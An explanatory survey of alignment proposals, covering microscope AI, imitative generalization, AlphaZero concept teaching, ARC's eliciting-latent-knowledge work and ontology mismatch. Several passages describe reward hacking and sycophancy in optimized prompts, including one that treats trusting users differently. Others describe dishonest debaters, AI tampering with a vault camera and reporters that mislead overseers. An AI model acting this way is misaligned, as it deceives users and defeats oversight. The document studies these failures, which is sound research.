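Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained networks. Microscope AI, an idea associated with the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, would use it to give people a network's knowledge. Developers train a network in the ordinary way, examine the representations it has learned, and use what they find, but never the network itself, to help people do a task.

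Barnes sees two safety advantages in this. Developers don't have to deploy anything that resembles an agent, and people can inspect the knowledge before they rely on it. Inspection gives them a chance to notice if a concept would fail in new situations, or if part of the network is optimizing for a goal of its own. They could also remove or modify the faulty part, although this is not central to the proposal.

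Imitative generalization would search directly among models that people can understand, whereas microscope AI would train a network first and extract its knowledge afterwards. Imitative generalization has a useful test, because each candidate's score depends on how well people predict with it. Microscope AI has no such test built in, so researchers could produce a convincing account of a network while missing much of what it has learned. However, microscope AI lets developers train the network by ordinary methods, without having to make it readable during training.

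Imitative generalization also differs from Microscope AI in that it ends by training a model to imitate the overseers and then using that model. This saves human labour but gives up the first of Microscope AI's safety advantages. The two methods may otherwise converge, since developers who start with a network trained on D and then improve its annotations are doing something close to extraction.

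Both methods need a network's knowledge to have some form that people can understand, and nobody has shown that it always does. Barnes suggests OpenAI's Microscope as an example of what such a form might look like. It collects several kinds of visualization for every significant neuron and layer in a set of image networks. The team that built it learned a lot about identifying dog breeds by playing with it. This is encouraging, but it is an anecdote about a subject that people can already see well and read about in good books.

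### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess is a better test, because computers play it far better than any person. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the network's internal activity.

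Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that human players did not already have. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. For each position, the researchers compared the network's activity along the continuation it preferred with its activity along worse ones. They represented a concept as a direction v in the space of this activity, and found it by solving

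**minimize ‖v‖₁ subject to v · a⁺ₜ ≥ v · a⁻ₜ at every step t**

Here a⁺ₜ is the activity after t moves of the preferred continuation, and a⁻ₜ is the activity at the same point in a worse one. The preferred continuation must score at least as high on the concept as the worse one at every step. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Minimizing ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, favours a v with mostly zero entries, so that the concept contains little irrelevant information.

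Most of these directions were useless for teaching. Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested whether it improved on others. This test eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then discarded 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from AlphaZero's games did not describe them consistently better than patterns from human games.

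Four grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers randomly split the puzzles between the first and last phases and never told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

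| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, although the fourth barely did. Results got better on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

One of the concepts involved improving the position of one's own pieces while exploiting weaknesses in the opponent's. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the black king's position, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. The grandmaster missed AlphaZero's plan in all four of the first puzzles for this concept but found it in two of the four new ones.

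*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier and longer version of the study, also describes a grandmaster's failure to learn a concept that involved valuing space and active pieces above material. In one of the first puzzles, the grandmaster found AlphaZero's move but missed some of the finer points behind it. In a later puzzle, the grandmaster rejected the right pawn advance because the opponent's rook could try to hold on to the extra material. AlphaZero rated the rook as badly placed in that role and continued the advance. The researchers suggest that the concept may be inherently difficult, or that the player needed more examples.

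The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That error seems too small given their own counts. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Since scores change by whole puzzles, the standard error would be at least about 0.3 if calculated across concepts in the usual way. If improvement and decline were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be improvements about 5% of the time. The researchers call the study a proof of concept and say a larger one is needed.

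It is also unclear what the players learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the second phase may only have prepared the players to look for strange moves, though they think players this experienced are less susceptible to such priming. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions would have helped to show whether this happened. The researchers made a similar comparison when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, and the concept examples worked better, but they did not make one for the grandmasters. But the scores may also understate what the players learned, because the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles and then chose another.

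The most useful result for imitative generalization is that people can learn something from a network without a written explanation. AlphaZero's examples served as z, and the new puzzles tested whether people could predict better with it. This supports Barnes's suspicion that examples can teach what is hard to put into words. But the players were among the best in the world, the concepts had been heavily filtered, and after the lesson the players' answers still differed from AlphaZero's on more than half of the puzzles. An overseer would need to use nearly everything relevant that the network had learned, including in situations unlike her examples.

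More time might have helped, and so might letting the players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies, as Schut and colleagues suggest. Another problem for imitative generalization is that the method for finding the concepts doesn't describe them, and the researchers warn that their own descriptions may not capture the concepts' full depth. An overseer who learns by example may predict better without being able to say what she has come to believe, which makes it hard for anyone to judge beforehand whether those beliefs are plausible.

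## Scoring and searching for the model, and what this costs

Even if researchers find a form for z that people can read, developers still have to compare candidates and search for a good one. To compare them, people have to judge how plausible each candidate is, but a z that could match a large neural network would contain far more than anyone can consider at once.

### Judging a z whose parts interact

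The likelihood part of the score is a sum over the examples in D, so people can judge one example at a time. The prior is a single number for the whole of z, and people can't judge it one claim at a time because the claims affect each other's plausibility. "Exports will double next year" is believable alongside "the country has opened a new port" but very strange alongside "the country is under blockade". A reader of Barnes's explanation raised this objection, saying they had no idea how to assign a prior to many big claims together, "even in theory". The reader added that people are bad at assigning priors even to fairly simple statements, and that this is the main reason people need science.

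Barnes agreed that people aren't necessarily good at assigning priors, but replied that developers have nothing better than the considered judgement of AI-assisted people. If those people thought a neural network's prior was better than their own, they could adopt it. Barnes saw science as mostly collecting data, which bears on the likelihood. Scientists still need a prior to choose among the infinitely many theories that fit the data, and they prefer simple and elegant ones.

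Barnes had a partial answer to the problem of interactions. People only have to judge whether a change to z makes it more or less plausible, not calculate the prior, and AI assistants can help them. Barnes wasn't sure how much of an obstacle would remain in practice.

This helps because most of z stays the same when one part changes. If a change replaces the statement s with s′ and leaves the rest, R, alone, the log prior changes by

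**log P(s′ | R) − log P(s | R)**

A person now compares two statements instead of two libraries. But both probabilities still depend on R, so she has to know which of the other claims, possibly thousands, are relevant to the change. Small errors can also add up. If a search makes 1,000 changes and people overrate each by 0.01 points, they end up overrating z by 10 points, which is more than the 7-point advantage the sensible rule began with in the invented husky example.

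### Statements that nearly repeat each other

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, examined the prior over a large z in notes from January 2021. The notes appeared in 2022 with replies from Shah and comments by Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher. Irving supposes that z is a network that generates statements on request, and asks how anyone could find their joint probability.

*Notes on Learning the Prior* reconstructs his argument and takes this probability to mean the chance that every statement the network can produce is true. On that reading, z has a probability of zero if any one statement is certainly false. The probability can also be low when every statement is almost certainly true. For example, a thousand independent statements, each 99% likely, have about a 0.004% chance of all being true.

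A low number isn't a problem in itself. Each of those statements lowers z's score by about 0.01 in natural logarithms, and a useful statement can offset that by improving predictions. But people have to know how independent the statements are, which is difficult.

Irving's example starts with four ways of saying that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that resembles a wolf. He assumes each has a probability of 0.9. Their joint probability is also about 0.9, because they are nearly the same claim. Adding "Tomatoes are usually red", also at 0.9, lowers the joint probability to about 0.8. Treating all five claims as independent would give 0.59. The error grows with the number of rewordings. A thousand versions of one 99% claim should lower z's score by about 0.01 points, but they lower it by 10 if people count them separately.

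Irving's example is meant to show why grouping the duplicates and counting each group once doesn't solve the problem. A generative network can often produce its sentences from points in a continuous space. Moving through this space in small steps, from the husky sentence to the tomato sentence, should produce a chain of statements in which neighbours mean almost the same thing but the two ends are unrelated. No step in the chain is a natural place to end one group and begin another.

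*Notes on Learning the Prior* cites an experiment in which Bowman and colleagues generated sentences in this way. The sentences between two endpoints were almost always grammatical, and neighbouring ones often shared their topic and vocabulary. But one path went straight from "I can't do it" to "I can do it". A z that contained both statements would have a probability of zero, so the network might have to attach a probability to each statement. That would make the prior over z even harder to define.

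### Estimating the whole from small groups

Irving thinks people manage to judge books and long arguments largely by picking out a few statements whose connections are simple enough to think through. He therefore considers an *n-way assumption*, under which the probability of z can be computed from the probabilities of all groups of n statements, for some small n. He calls the idea vague and doesn't say how to do the computation.

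The assumption is false if taken literally, as *Notes on Learning the Prior* shows with a four-sided die. Take these two sets of statements about one roll:

| Statements | Chance that any given pair is true | Chance that all three are true |
|---|---|---|
| "1 or 2", "1 or 3", "1 or 4" | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| "1 or 2", "1 or 3", "2 or 3" | 1/4 | 0 |

Each single statement has a probability of one half, and each pair has a probability of one quarter. We can't tell from these probabilities that the second set is impossible. A dishonest debater could correctly quote the probability of every pair as evidence that the whole set is fairly likely. Similar examples exist for larger groups, so increasing n doesn't remove the problem.

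Shah thought an ordinary debate might still settle the probability of z. In his sketch, one debater says z has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, with 10⁻¹³ for the first half and 10⁻¹⁷ for the second half given the first. The other says 10⁻²⁴, because the second half should get 10⁻¹¹. They keep dividing the part they disagree about until it is a single sentence, and then a person judges.

Irving replied that this seems to assume that pairs of statements are enough. Shah then said the difficulty was in the last step, where the person must judge one sentence given all the others. He expected the debaters to argue about this by quoting from the rest of z, as they would from any large reference work. If they couldn't, he asked, wouldn't debate also fail on ordinary questions? Irving answered that a judge may be able to settle some questions but not others. Neither could say what a transcript would look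 like or whether a person could check it. Irving took this as evidence that a workable procedure may not exist, or may at least take work to find.

Irving's argument is stronger. Dividing z into halves is easy, but it leaves all the interactions to the final judgement, and nobody knows how to make that judgement.

They also disagreed about whether an approximate version of the assumption would be safe. Shah expected that a more capable AI searching more arguments would eventually find one that exploited the approximation, so n might have to grow with the AI's intelligence. Irving compared the assumption to computer arithmetic. In a well-designed calculation, the rounding error stays within known limits for every input, however intelligent the AI searching for an exception. Developers would need a similar limit for the n-way assumption, which would require understanding how the assumption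 fails. Irving also acknowledged that the whole method may not work.

In a later comment on the *Notes*, Irving suggested two ways to stay safe. Probabilities computed from small groups might be accurate enough that what they miss is smaller than the safety margin. Alternatively, if something else solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, developers could restrict the AI to acting on knowledge that people can interpret. The second option offers little support for imitative generalization, which was supposed to help solve that problem.

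### Inconsistencies that no single debate reveals

If people could estimate the prior over all of z, they could check that the probabilities of mutually exclusive possibilities don't add up to more than one, a check that debate lacks. Suppose there are 100 such possibilities and each debate covers only five. A dishonest debater could claim every time that those five have a combined probability of 50%. Each claim might be accepted, but over 20 debates they would add up to 1,000%. Irving calls this strategy "lie via normalization". He imagines a very long loop of related statements, with any one debate covering only part of it. Imitative generalization would have to sample statements from the whole loop and lower the probabilities if their total was too high.

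He takes a more familiar example from the economist Tyler Cowen. Suppose that government stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, and that a higher minimum wage makes sense only if supply responds weakly. An AI could recommend each policy in a separate conversation without contradicting itself in either.

Hubinger suggested a remedy that extends *cross-examination*, a form of debate in which one side can question separate copies of its opponent. He would let a debater cite what the opponent would have said about a different question. This would expose the two policies as inconsistent, unless the inconsistency were spread over so many answers that nobody could summarize it for a human judge. Hubinger acknowledges that limit for a related scheme based on a prediction market. So for now, people can check parts of z against each other, but they have no reliable way to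 score all of it.

### Searching where there is no gradient

The search has a different problem, which is that words can't be changed gradually. Gradient descent works on a neural network because a small change to a weight makes a small change to the output, so the error can be used to calculate which way to move each weight. But replacing "coat" with "background" turns one rule about huskies into another in a single step, and the first rule's score gives no direction towards the second. Trying every possible text isn't feasible either, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰⁰⁰ different texts of 500 words.

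Christiano suggests letting people guide the search by proposing versions of z, or small changes to the current one. Developers train a generative model to imitate these proposals. The model turns a list of numbers into a proposal, so the search can adjust the numbers gradually. The set of all such lists is called a *latent space*. The likelihood imitator would also work with the numbers instead of the text. Barnes suggests something similar for dog breeds, where labellers write different hypotheses about what each breed looks like and a model learns to imitate them.

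Christiano's approach assumes that learning to imitate the proposals is easy compared with the rest of the optimization, and that searching the latent space is easier than the corresponding search over neural networks. He found both assumptions quite plausible in 2020 but gave no experiment for either. The model may also propose only the sort of thing people already think of, which is a serious limit when z is supposed to hold what gradient descent could discover. His answer is to train the model on the proposals of amplified humans, but he says that how to do this is another open problem in machine learning.

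If z is too large to write down, the search would end with a short list of numbers and a model that expands it into readable material on request. This makes the search more manageable but makes it harder to judge how plausible z is. A generator smooth enough to search is likely to produce the long chains of near-duplicates that Irving worries about.

Because the imitators are neural networks, developers can also use them to guide the search. They can compute which small shifts in a word's numerical representation would raise the predicted score, then look for a real word in that direction. GCG, a similar method for language model prompts, can produce strings of random-looking characters that change a model's behaviour. Such a string would be useless as z, because its high score would come from a weakness in the imitator, which developers would have to correct with fresh human judgements.

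### Prompts as a small test

A language model's *system prompt* is a short set of standing instructions, given before a conversation, that changes how the model answers. *Prompt optimization*, which searches for better instructions without changing the model's weights, is so far the closest thing to a working search for a readable z.

*Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (Biddulph et al., 2026) used a method called GEPA. One language model, the executor, answers a set of examples under the current prompt. A second, the optimizer, reads the examples, answers and rewards, then writes a new prompt by making an intelligent guess instead of following a gradient. The procedure repeats and keeps the prompts that receive the highest rewards.

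The researchers wanted to find out whether optimized prompts reveal *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a flaw in its scoring instead of doing the task. They built three settings with deliberate flaws:

- **Hinted MMLU** consists of multiple-choice questions. Half of them come with a hint that points to a wrong answer, and the reward favours following the hint.
- **Targeted Sycophancy** has simulated users who ask about mistaken or speculative ideas. Records of past conversations show that some users trust AI advice uncritically, and the reward favours agreeing with those users.
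- **Word Chain** asks the model to link words through common phrases, such as ROCK, ROLL and DICE, and then to criticize its own chain. Another language model grades the work after reading the criticism, so admitting a flaw can lower the reward.

They compared the prompts with models that had learned the same tasks by reinforcement learning, which stores what it learns in the weights. They checked whether the hack was described in the text of the prompts and whether it was mentioned in the reasoning that the trained models wrote before answering. A significant majority of the prompts that caused frequent hacking described the hack. Trained models that hacked about as often mentioned it less consistently, and this held in all three settings.

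One prompt from Targeted Sycophancy explicitly instructs the model to look through the user's history for signs of consulting professionals or checking facts. The model should dismiss the user's suspicion as a delusion or an error if it finds these signs, and confirm the suspicion if the user tends to act on advice without review. The trained models very rarely mentioned treating the two kinds of user differently.

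Biddulph and colleagues then had a language model delete the parts of each prompt that described hacking. This generally reduced the hacking and improved performance on the real task. MATS, the research programme where they did the work, also lists a technique that shortens prompts by removing instructions that only distract a reader.

A commenter on the work saw "big similarities to imitative generalization" and knew of no earlier empirical work on that proposal. The prompt resembles z, the executor resembles a person who reasons with it, and the reward takes the place of the fit to D. Deleting the hack is a rough substitute for the human prior, but it happens after the search, whereas imitative generalization would weigh each candidate's plausibility during the search. The prompt's reader is also a language model that already knows a great deal, rather than a person who has to learn from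 z. The prompts are short enough for one person to inspect carefully, so the experiment avoids the problem of scoring a huge z.

Within those limits, it offers some evidence about the search. In two of the three settings, no optimized prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. Biddulph and colleagues suggest some strategies may be hard to put into words, though they expect better methods to narrow the gap. Showing the optimizer examples from a model already trained by reinforcement learning closed part of the gap, even when the examples left out that model's reasoning. By analogy, an ordinary network trained on D might guide the search for z, but developers would then have to pay for training both.

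Another limit is that readable instructions record only what changes the reader's behaviour. In an early version of Word Chain, the executor often left out the self-criticism before any optimization, so the prompt didn't need an instruction to omit it. Similarly, if human overseers share a mistaken assumption that doesn't harm their predictions on D, it may never appear in z.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Multi-Judge Prompt Optimization*, observe that existing prompt optimization methods often trade the quality of the signal that guides the search against the computation required. They propose using gradients to guide the search, aiming to adapt language models without retraining them. Replacing everything a large network has learned would need a much more powerful search.

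### A z that misleads its readers

The search favours a z that people find plausible and that helps them predict D. A true account of the world should do well on both counts, but so might a persuasive one that is false where nobody can check it. Some steps of the procedure protect against this better than others.

Comparing people's predictions with the known answers catches any falsehood that makes them predict D badly, but not one that affects only the new questions in D′. Suppose z contains the sentence "The vault's new cameras are impossible to hack", and D contains no questions about those cameras. The sentence doesn't affect the fit, so only the judgement of plausibility can count against it.

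In principle this is enough. Every claim that isn't certain lowers the prior, so the best z would leave out any such claim that doesn't improve the fit. Christiano uses a version of this argument for a z so large that a model produces it one word at a time. The system that argues that z is implausible has an incentive to point out any passage that makes z needlessly complicated, so z should contain no passage that is first used on D′. This holds only if someone finds the passage and people judge it correctly. A falsehood that is part of a useful rule is harder to remove, because deleting the rule would also worsen the predictions.

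People judge how plausible z is by reading it, so persuasive writing makes their judgement less reliable and can give z a higher score than it deserves. Collecting new judgements and retraining the imitators corrects the score if z fooled only the imitators, but not if it also fooled the people. In a debate, an opponent would at least have a reason to attack such a z. After the search, people take z as given when they answer questions from D′, and the final model copies their answers, so no later step catches the error.

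In a few cases in the deletion experiment, the language model removed the main description of the hack but left harmless-looking remnants that still caused some hacking. The researchers think a careful person could probably notice these remnants in a single prompt. Noticing them would be much harder in a z the size of a neural network.

A z could also describe a process with aims of its own. Christiano worried that an ordinary network might learn a program that predicts well only to serve another goal, and a search for good predictions could bring such a program into z as a method for people to follow. One commenter on his essay asked how a system that starts with an unsafe prior could learn a safe one, since an agent able to influence the system through the unsafe prior would have every reason to influence the new one too. The commenter saw only two defences, either a search too weak to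 hide such an agent in z or interpretability tools good enough to find it, even though the agent would try to look safe to whatever tools people used.

Steiner raised the related possibility that a large z contains patterns that teach the imitators facts without resembling human writing. He considered using another model to check that z resembles human text, but a check strict enough to exclude every such pattern would also exclude from z anything beyond human knowledge. Christiano replied that z's only purpose is to help a person predict, so it must remain readable. This is a good answer when a person reads z directly, since the imitators learn only from human answers, but it is weaker when AI assistants read z for her, because a pattern that influences the assistants can then change the human answers too.

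The human prior is therefore the main safeguard against both kinds of misleading z, but it is also the part of the score that people have the most trouble computing when z is large.

### Whether the method can match ordinary training

Christiano's original essay raised the concern that the method may take too much computation even if people can supply all the judgements. For the method to be competitive, finding z has to be nearly as easy as training a network directly on D, and he thought it looked harder. Searching for z and learning to predict answers that depend on z might each be harder than ordinary training, and doing both at once could add to the difficulty.

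In early 2022 ARC offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for strategies that could get past its known counterexamples. In the discussion, a commenter proposed as a counterexample to imitative generalization that it might be harder for a model to match what a person would infer from a question and z than to learn the answer directly.

A model that predicts protein structures has to learn about proteins, but one that predicts what a person with z would say about them may also have to learn how she and her assistants reason, including the mistakes they make. There is less extra to learn if z is an annotated network and she just reads off its output, since predicting her answer then takes little more than running the network. But in that case she has learned almost nothing from the network.

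Christiano points out that the imitator has to be accurate only near the current z, which reduces the number of candidates it must handle but doesn't make human reasoning about any one candidate easier to predict. If z is already very good, people's answers will be close to the truth, and an ordinary predictor could nearly match them. But a predictor that ignored z would give every candidate the same fit, so the search would have no basis for choosing between them. The imitator has to learn how people's answers change with z, which an ordinary predictor never has to learn.

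Using z still takes less work than having amplified humans consult D for every question. But Christiano compares the method with an unaligned system trained on D, and the saving may not be enough to make it competitive. He also wanted the results to be as good as that system's. He expected a z of a few pages to give worse forecasts than a person who had spent years practising on D.

*Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022) explains why ARC treats this kind of cost as so serious. ARC hopes that training a reporter will cost perhaps 10% as much as training the predictor, in which case doubling the reporter's cost adds only about 9% to the total. Changing how the predictor learns is much more expensive. The search for z is closer to changing the predictor, since z has to contain what the predictor knows. Even if the search took no more computation than training the predictor, developers who did both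 would pay about twice as much as for the predictor alone. They could avoid this by using the imitated human forecasts in place of the predictor, but only if those forecasts were equally accurate.

Another proposal in the discussion was to reward an AI for having internal concepts that people can recognize. ARC replied that unrestricted gradient descent might find an incomprehensible model that predicts best, and that developers who insisted on familiar concepts could lose to others who did not. To rule this out, someone would have to show that every incomprehensible model has a comprehensible counterpart that performs as well. Imitative generalization would require the same proof, because it also restricts the search to models that people can use.

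If the objection about computation holds, it raises a safety problem as well as an expense. Developers with limited computation would have to stop the search at a weaker z, and their overseers would again know less than the predictor. A reporter could then mislead them in the way ARC has described for people who learn through science. That would be enough for ARC to reject the method as a worst-case solution.

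ARC acknowledged that forcing an AI to use familiar concepts might work in practice if the loss in performance was small and developers agreed not to build the more dangerous alternative. Imitative generalization might also work under those conditions, especially for a narrow set of important questions where people would accept slower or less accurate predictions. Nobody has measured the size of this loss, because nobody has yet run the full procedure on a problem where people need z.

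## When the best model contains none of our familiar concepts

Suppose developers overcome these difficulties and, with the resources they have, find a z that people can work with and that predicts D as well as an ordinary network would. ARC's researchers argue that the method can still fail, because the overseer may have no way to use z to answer the questions she cares about.

The hope is that the search will add to a person's net without changing what is already there. She might learn how transistors behave while nodes such as "diamond" and "robber" keep their meaning. She would then understand the attack on the computer's memory and still know what it means for the diamond to be gone. But the score doesn't guarantee this. If a net with no node for a diamond predicts the footage better, the search may select it. The human prior counts against a net that discards nearly everything a person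 believes, but with enough data a better fit outweighs the prior.

An overseer with such a net could predict in detail what the camera will show, including a diamond, but she still couldn't say whether the diamond is in the room, because z would have no variable for that. Christiano and colleagues call this an *ontology mismatch*. An ontology is the set of things that exist according to a model.

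The search could also keep the familiar nodes but change what they mean. Christiano and colleagues consider this just as bad, or worse if nobody notices. If "diamond" came to stand for anything that makes the camera show a diamond, the overseer would keep answering questions about it with full confidence.

In the worst case, AI systems quickly build a broad and very useful model of the world that nobody understands, and developers have a strong incentive to use it. Christiano and colleagues set aside the hope that developers would need gradient descent only for narrow subjects such as transistors, and that people could keep their own model of everything else. It is unclear how the narrow models would fit together, or how narrow they would have to be to be safe.

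### How two models of the world can differ

The easiest mismatch to imagine is one where the AI models the world at a lower level than people do. People think about solid objects, liquids and "complicated stuff we don't quite understand", while the AI thinks about atoms and empty space. Christiano and colleagues find this case useful for building examples but don't expect it to be the real problem. If it did occur, ordinary science would have an unusually good chance of keeping up, because scientists could trace how the AI's lower-level structures make up the familiar ones. The right translation between the two would probably also be fairly easy to pick out.

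An AI could also work at a higher level. It might predict the long-term future from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread through societies, without referring to what any individual believes or wants. It should still be good at predicting what individuals will say, so in principle someone could derive facts about them from its model. But a reporter trained on top of this model might learn to imitate people's answers instead of deriving those facts.

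Christiano and colleagues worry most about a messy mismatch, in which the AI's variables are neither parts nor summaries of ours and may not even look like abstractions. The AI might mix beliefs about the world with habits of reasoning, or rely on a tangle of correlations that captures real regularities without any hierarchy. They point to large language models, in which researchers recognize some structures and computations but not many others. These models may mostly use human concepts that nobody has located yet. Some of their computation may also have no short explanation, and they may become harder to understand as they pass human ability.

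The messy case is hard to argue against because it is so loosely described. Christiano and colleagues admit that they lack the language to describe it well, and they find the optimistic story plausible too. The messy case is therefore poorly supported as a forecast. But their method requires a solution that works for every possible predictor, so they need only a coherent example of a mismatch, which they give in an appendix.

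### Gliders in the Game of Life

John Conway's Game of Life takes place on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells die or stay dead.

In the example, these rules are the physics of the whole world. The people who live there see only how many cells are alive in each region of 1,000 by 1,000 cells. From these totals they have learned to recognize a few kinds of object. An A has size 4 and stays still, a B has size 3 and moves back and forth, and a D has size 5 and moves diagonally. People describe anything confusing as "active" or "stable". They believe that colliding objects become active, and that something active turns stable on 10% of steps, decays into an A on 5% and emits a D on 2%.

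The rules for the cells explain all of this without randomness. An A is a two-by-two square, in which every cell has three live neighbours and survives. A B is a row of three. Its end cells die because each has only one live neighbour, while the cells above and below the middle one come alive, so the row becomes a column, and the next step turns it back. A D is a glider, a pattern that reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps. People can only give odds for the result of a collision, but anyone who knew the exact state of the cells could compute it.

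The AI's predictor has learned the rules for cells. It starts with a probability for every possible history of the grid, discards the histories that contradict the observed totals, and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one.

A person given this model as her z can forecast the totals better than anyone before her, and she can work out how likely any particular cell is to be alive. But she can't say where the D now at location (4, 10) will be in four steps, because z contains no D. People with the old model could have answered (5, 11) at once. To answer, she has to know which arrangement of cells people have been calling a D.

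A direct translator stores the pattern of cells that matches each object, and adds up the probabilities of all the histories in which that pattern appears at the right place and time. A human simulator takes the totals that people would see, applies their reasoning about objects, and reports the conclusion they would reach, so it doesn't need the patterns.

These reporters can disagree. Suppose a collision leaves a region whose total stays at five. The region might contain a glider, which always has five live cells, or a "boat", a five-cell pattern that never moves. With only that total, people can only estimate the odds of a D by comparing how often collisions emit one with how often they leave something stable. The predictor may have inferred from earlier totals that the region holds a boat. If so, the direct translator would report that there is no D, while the human simulator would still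 give people's odds.

Translation is easy here because a glider has only five cells, but Christiano and colleagues use the example to show how translation could become harder than imitating people. A translator has to contain the whole pattern for each object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. An object of 1,000 by 1,000 cells could need a million entries, each alive or dead. A simulator needs only people's rules for how objects behave, and the rule "moves diagonally" is the same length for a huge object as for a small one. The translator also takes longer to run on larger objects because it has to check every cell in a pattern to find it, while human inference uses totals, which Christiano and colleagues assume get coarser as the objects get larger. For large enough objects, the human simulator could be both simpler and faster than the direct translator, in which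 case training that favours simple or fast solutions would favour the wrong reporter.

Christiano and colleagues claim only that this is possible. Many large patterns in the Game of Life consist of smaller parts that repeat, so a translator could describe them in much less space. The argument works best for objects without such regularity, and it is not obvious that diamonds and people lack it.

### Recognizing the right translation

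Anyone who watched the cells for a while would probably notice the gliders. This suggests a reply to the whole counterexample. People may not have been able to find the best net by doing science, but once they have it, they can inspect it to see how it makes its predictions.

Christiano and colleagues compare this to meeting the aliens who are simulating our universe. The aliens give us the code, enough computing power to run it, and the renderer that turns the simulation into a video of ourselves walking around and talking. Civilization might have taken tens of thousands of years to discover the rules, but with the running code, we might find out in a few years which parts of it correspond to people, chairs and diamonds. The right correspondence might be obvious once we found it, as if everything had "clicked into place". If people could reliably recognize it, developers might be able to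 train a reporter to match it.

This is a reasonable hope, but it doesn't satisfy Christiano and colleagues, who want to know how people would recognize the right correspondence in any net they might be handed. They have no procedure for doing this. They don't expect anyone to have time to carry one out in full, but they want to be convinced that a team of people, or a large enough debate, could do it eventually.

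According to "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", without a correspondence between the model's concepts and ours, the method leaves people with the original problem. They have a model that predicts the video very well, but they still need a way to find out whether the diamond is safe. They can label some cases and search for a reporter that fits the labels, but a human simulator will fit them too. The human simulator will also look right to anyone who judges a correspondence by whether its answers make sense.

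A commenter in ARC's online discussion of the 2021 report tried to get round this by matching the two models through their behaviour. A state in the AI's model would count as close to a state in the human model if both led to similar observations whatever actions anyone took. Another participant objected that tampering could defeat this. If someone connected the vault's camera and actuators to a box that simulates what a person expects to happen, the tampered state would perfectly match the human idea of a safe diamond, whatever had happened to the real one. The commenter replied that such a state would be hard to reach and maintain, since events outside the box could expose it. The objector was more worried that achieving the real goal might be even harder, which would give an AI reason to build the box. Comparing predictions is therefore not enough. The correspondence has to depend on how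 the AI's model arrives at its predictions, and nobody has specified exactly what that dependence should be.

Christiano and colleagues call the search for this correspondence *ontology identification*. Christiano became interested in it because of imitative generalization, which he had hoped would let people learn what a dangerous AI knew without building the AI. But if such an AI cares about something simple in its own terms, such as what its sensors read, people who adopt its model still can't tell whether its plans are dangerous. In 2021 the group didn't know whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of getting AI to report what it knows.

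### Asking only questions with a clear answer

Christiano and colleagues want correct answers only to questions that people already understand, in cases where anyone who knew what had happened would agree on the answer. They therefore don't count borderline cases as failures. Meeting this goal requires much less than having overseers translate everything in the AI's model, which would be hopeless.

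One of their examples is an AI that describes the world as fields in which nothing stays the same from one moment to the next. Someone asks it whether a chair is the same one she sat on a minute ago. To answer, the AI only has to distinguish the usual reason the chair looks the same, which is that nothing happened to it, from unusual ones, such as somebody replacing it with a copy. It doesn't need a theory of what makes a chair the same chair. Similarly, people who ask about the diamond want to know whether it appears on the screen because it is sitting in front of a working camera.

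The AI doesn't have to teach people its concepts. Suppose people believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while the AI knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the AI should say that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern that people call miasma. If someone looked up the guest list and poisoned them all, it should say that miasma wasn't the cause. Christiano and colleagues wouldn't treat a wrong answer in either case as a strong counterexample, because the idea of miasma is too vague to settle most questions.

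Limiting the questions this way makes imitative generalization's task much smaller. Overseers need to know how z corresponds to only a few ordinary concepts in clear cases. They don't need a name for every variable in z, an account of how each attack works, or a definition of "diamond" that covers every arrangement of carbon atoms. Christiano and colleagues think this may be enough to use powerful AI safely. If AI keeps people safe and gives them time, they can leave the harder questions about what they want to their future selves. And if it becomes unclear whether people are alive and well, something has already gone wrong. The limited questions don't cover manipulation too subtle for people to recognize, for which Christiano and colleagues have only a tentative, separate plan.

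Two participants in ARC's online discussion doubted the distinction between clear and unclear questions. Ramana Kumar didn't see how a question could have a clear answer if no set of observations would let people find it. ARC replied that such cases are easy to construct in simple toy universes. The Game of Life example is one such case, since the cells determine whether a glider is in a certain place even if people who see only totals can never find out.

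Charlie Steiner's objection is harder to answer. He argued that human judgements always carry details of how people model the world, and that an AI under pressure to find favourable cases may find the ones where those details matter. An AI that searches millions of plans could favour plans that leave the diamond in a state people never thought about. ARC's restriction defines which wrong answers count as failures, but it doesn't limit the search to plans whose outcomes are clear. ARC's best defence is that people could reject any plan with an unclear outcome, but they would first have to know that it was unclear.

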